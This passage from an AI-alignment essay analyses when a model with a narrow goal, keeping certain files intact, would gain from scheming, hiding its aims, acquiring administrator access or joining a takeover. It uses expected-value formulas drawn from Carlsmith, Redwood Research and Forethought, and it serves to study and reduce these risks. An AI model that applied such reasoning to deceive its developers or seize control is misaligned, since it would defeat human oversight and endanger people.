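However, the narrow goal may hardly need protecting. The check rewards intact files, so a model that openly looks after them scores well, and training is unlikely to change its goal much. The goal conflicts with training only when the model would lose reward by protecting the files after the check, for example by canceling a midnight deletion instead of finishing a job. The model therefore has little reason to hide its goal, although it would also lose little by doing so. Carlsmith argues more generally that training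 tends to shape motives toward things that go along with reward, which makes gaming the training less of a sacrifice.

### Whether enough power arrives in time

Some models might be content if their goals survived into later training episodes. Carlsmith's example is a curious model that expects better chances to explore later. Such a model has no motive to help an AI escape, and may show its true aims in later episodes. But if developers destroy the sandbox after every run, later episodes offer little to a model that wants files to last. Its files from the current run will be gone long before it has any power. Waiting for an escape from human control could be worthwhile only if the model cared about files in general, or about files on a real server.

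The AI that preserves its goal may also not be the one that eventually escapes. Carlsmith imagines a developer that trains a new model each year, with only the third able to escape. The first could preserve its goal and gain nothing, unless it could influence what its successors want. He adds that similar training might give the successors similar goals anyway. The first model would then not need to guard its own goal, but it might still hide its aims and help the third model escape. A developer who used the same end-state check on every generation would make similar goals more likely.

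A goal can extend beyond the episode and still be too short-term to make scheming worthwhile. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model trained on ten-minute episodes cares about gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme for an escape. Similarly, a model that wants the files to work until tomorrow morning cares about events after a 3 p.m. update, but no likely takeover would be complete by morning. Carlsmith sees only weak reasons to expect goals that give all times equal weight. He also warns that if AI progress is fast, the wait for an opportunity could be short enough to make scheming worthwhile even for a fairly impatient model.

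Even a successful takeover may leave a particular model with little. Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years, with many AI systems competing for power. That model might get a small share of the power or none. A small share could be enough for a model that wants some files kept, if the servers survived the uprising, but it would be worth much less to a model that wants the whole future to go well.

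### What the model gives up

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for gaining power that people did not intend it to have, with its best alternative. In symbols, the rogue option is better when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is the chance of success, S is the value of succeeding, F is the value of trying and failing, and N is the value of the best alternative. S takes account of anything the AI dislikes doing along the way. Carlsmith's example is an employee with an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money for a life on the run, how content she is with her job, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

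Keeping administrator access is a small-scale version of this choice. Suppose the files face a 10 percent chance of loss before a check the next morning. Access would cut that to 1 percent but leave two points' worth of jobs unfinished. If the model values the files at L points, its expected totals are

without access: 8 − 0.10 × L

with access: 6 − 0.01 × L

Access is better only if 0.09 × L is more than 2, so L must be above about 22. A model that values the files at 5 points, the size of the designer's deduction, would gain 0.45 points from the extra safety and lose 2. But L measures how much the model cares about the files, and the model may not learn the designer's figure in training. If it has learned to treat losing the files as a disaster that takes away 100 points, access brings a net gain of 7.

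A model that wants as many paperclips as possible is an extreme case. In Carlsmith's illustration, it could make perhaps a dozen in training before anyone corrected it, or 10^70 after a takeover, so even a tiny chance of takeover looks worth pursuing. A model that wants to make at least one paperclip would do better to make the dozen now, unless it can't make any during the episode. In that case it loses nothing by waiting, so scheming may be its best plan despite its modest goal. The file goal is usually more like the one-paperclip goal of a model that can make paperclips during the episode, because protecting the files is part of the job.

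A model with a general concern for the future has much more to gain from power, since there are always more people to help. But it may also object more strongly to the methods of scheming, because caring about people might make it unwilling to deceive them or put them at risk. That would lower S. Wanting working files gives a model no such reason to object, although its other values may.

### Why a missing end date makes control valuable

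Suppose the files face a constant 1 percent chance of loss each day, and control of the server would cut this to 0.1 percent. The chance that they survive n days is (1 − daily risk)^n.

| How long the files must last | Chance at 1% daily risk | Chance at 0.1% daily risk | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 30 days | 74.0% | 97.0% | 23 |
| 1 year | 2.6% | 69.4% | 67 |

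Control barely changes the chance that the files survive a single day, but it raises their chance of surviving a year from about 3 percent to about 69 percent. For a model that values the files at 5 points and has to give up 2 for control, control is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by more than 40 percentage points. It does so once the files have to last about two months.

With a daily risk of loss of 0.1 percent, the files have about a 3 percent chance of surviving ten years. The model would have to cut the daily risk to 0.01 percent to bring that chance back to 69 percent. If it wants the files to last forever, no constant risk above zero is low enough, so it can always benefit from more control.

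A deadline doesn't completely solve the problem if the model keeps trying to become more certain that it has reached its goal. In *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, whose job is to fill one cauldron with water. A full cauldron earns the broom the highest possible score. But if the broom is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it can raise its expected score by using them to become slightly surer. *Task goal*, a reference entry on the same example, gives the broom until 1 p.m. and reaches the same conclusion, because the broom can keep pouring until then.

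The entry proposes a broom that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron at least 90 percent full. Such a broom has no reason to keep pouring, though the rule still allows it to flood the workshop. A similar rule for the files would accept any plan with a 95 percent chance of keeping them for a year. It would make the model stop seeking control only if ordinary care could achieve that chance, which it can't when the daily risk of losing the files is 1 percent.

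Carlsmith thinks stories of endless checking make most sense for a superintelligence that faces no obstacles. The extra certainty is worth very little, so any real drawback outweighs it. The schemers he describes are still at a serious disadvantage against humans. His argument is convincing for a cauldron that is almost certainly full, but much less convincing for files with a 3 percent chance of lasting the year.

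### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

The company could reduce the risk itself by keeping several backups and testing them regularly. Suppose this gives the files a 95 percent chance of lasting the year, and that taking control as well would raise it to 99.9 percent. Suppose also that if the model tries to take control and fails, staff wipe everything and the files are lost. If the model cares only about the files, F is zero and it needs p to exceed N/S:

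without backups: 0.026 / 0.694, or about 4 percent

with backups: 0.95 / 0.999, or about 95 percent

The model has the same goal in both cases. Without backups, scheming can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, but with them the model has to be almost certain of success for it to be worthwhile.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems with unintended wants that people could easily meet. It compares these wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, yet hunger is compatible with being a good person when food is available. Developers could likewise give high scores to an AI that wants them, for as long as it appears to cooperate. If this gives the AI 99 percent of what it could hope for, it has a reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds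 0.99 times its confidence that developers will keep their word. If it is 90 percent confident of that, its chance of success must exceed about 89 percent.

How the AI values additional resources also matters. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources and which has an even chance of taking over the universe. Developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. The paper then considers an AI that values w dollars at

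1 − e^(−0.01w)

In the second case, the AI's satisfaction can never reach 1, but $394 already brings it to about 0.98. Offering that sum is enough to make the AI cooperate, even if it sees only a 51 percent chance that people will pay. The wish to keep a few files is closer to this case, because copies of the files provide most of what the model wants. A general concern for the future may be closer to the first case.

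However, a goal with no end date is hard to satisfy. Redwood Research says this of motives that depend on distant or future events in general, because developers don't have tight control over such events. Backing up files for a year costs very little, but nobody can guarantee that the files will exist in a century, and the model may not believe a promise to keep them. Redwood Research also warns against satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants when it has ambitious ones too. If a tenth of its motivation is a desire for power, satisfying the rest could let that desire determine its behavior, though the AI would still have something to lose by getting caught.

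### How far the analysis of fitness-seekers carries over

Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models that aim to do well in training, including on-episode reward-seekers, and gives three reasons to consider them safer than schemers with ambitious, long-term goals:

- People can often give them what they want at little cost, so they have less reason to overthrow anyone.
- Copies of the same system may not cooperate, because each wants a high score for its own work.
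- Many of them care only about the current task, so they can't wait years for a better opportunity and are likely to misbehave visibly early on.

Like a wish for a high score today, a wish for working files is easy to satisfy, at least over short periods. The other two advantages of wanting a high score may not carry over, because copies of a model that all want the same files to last share an aim, and with no end date they can wait. By this comparison, a lasting goal about files is more dangerous than a wish for a high score today, even though both are modest.

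Redwood Research also doubts that modest goals will stay modest during deployment. One copy might acquire an ambitious goal by chance, from being given an ambitious task, or by reflecting on what it wants when reward no longer has a clear meaning in its situation. The goal could then spread to other copies through shared memory or code. Long-term goals have an advantage here because they give a model a reason to preserve and spread them, which a wish for a high score today does not.

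Giving a model what it wants might contribute to such a change. In its earlier essay on fitness-seekers, Redwood Research describes an AI that wants influence over what happens during its deployment. Once it has all the influence it can get in the near term, a formerly minor interest in longer-term influence may come to guide its decisions. Likewise, a model whose files are safe for this year might start to focus on next year. Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative.

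A very capable system might use force even if its goal never changed. Redwood Research argues that taking over could become the most reliable way to secure even a modest outcome, because people are unpredictable and might later stop providing it. Redwood is somewhat doubtful that wanting reward on the current episode would by itself lead an AI to take over the entire world. It is more worried about AI systems that care about their long-term success, since they would have to trust people to keep respecting their interests once far more powerful systems exist.

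The inequality gives the same result, because as p approaches 1, the value of failure drops out and the rogue option is better whenever S is greater than N. Raising the files' chance of survival from 95 to 99.9 percent would then be enough to make going rogue worthwhile, unless the model objected to what it had to do. Carlsmith similarly concludes that an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways needs only a little ambition to prefer doing so. He thinks it far from obvious that the first superintelligent system would be in that position, because other capable AI systems would already exist and could help to restrain it.

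### Which limits matter most

Of the four limits, only an end date can remove the reason to scheme on its own. If a model's goal for the files ends before the model could escape, power gained later can't serve that goal, however strong the goal was until then. This protection depends on how soon escape becomes possible and on whether the model learns the end date, which checking the files at 3 p.m. doesn't ensure.

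If the goal lasts long enough, whether scheming is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it takes to satisfy the goal, at least while a takeover might fail. Developers can change this after training, for example by keeping better backups, without finding out exactly what the model wants or changing its goals. But this no longer protects against scheming if the model becomes nearly certain that it can take control.

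A limit on size is most useful against plans that are unlikely to succeed. It caps what the model can gain, so a tiny chance of success can't justify a large sacrifice, as it could for the model whose goal was to make 10^70 paperclips. The limit doesn't help much when the model has little to lose, as with files that will almost certainly disappear unless it acts.

Of the ways to limit a goal, narrowing its subject offers the least protection against scheming. A model that wants to keep one file safe forever might need power over everyone who could delete it, as well as over the building and the electricity supply. Narrow goals are usually safer because they also tend to be small and easy to satisfy. A broad goal can be safer still if it ends soon. A model that wants everyone at the company to have a pleasant afternoon cares about far more than one file, but it has no use for power once the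 afternoon is over.
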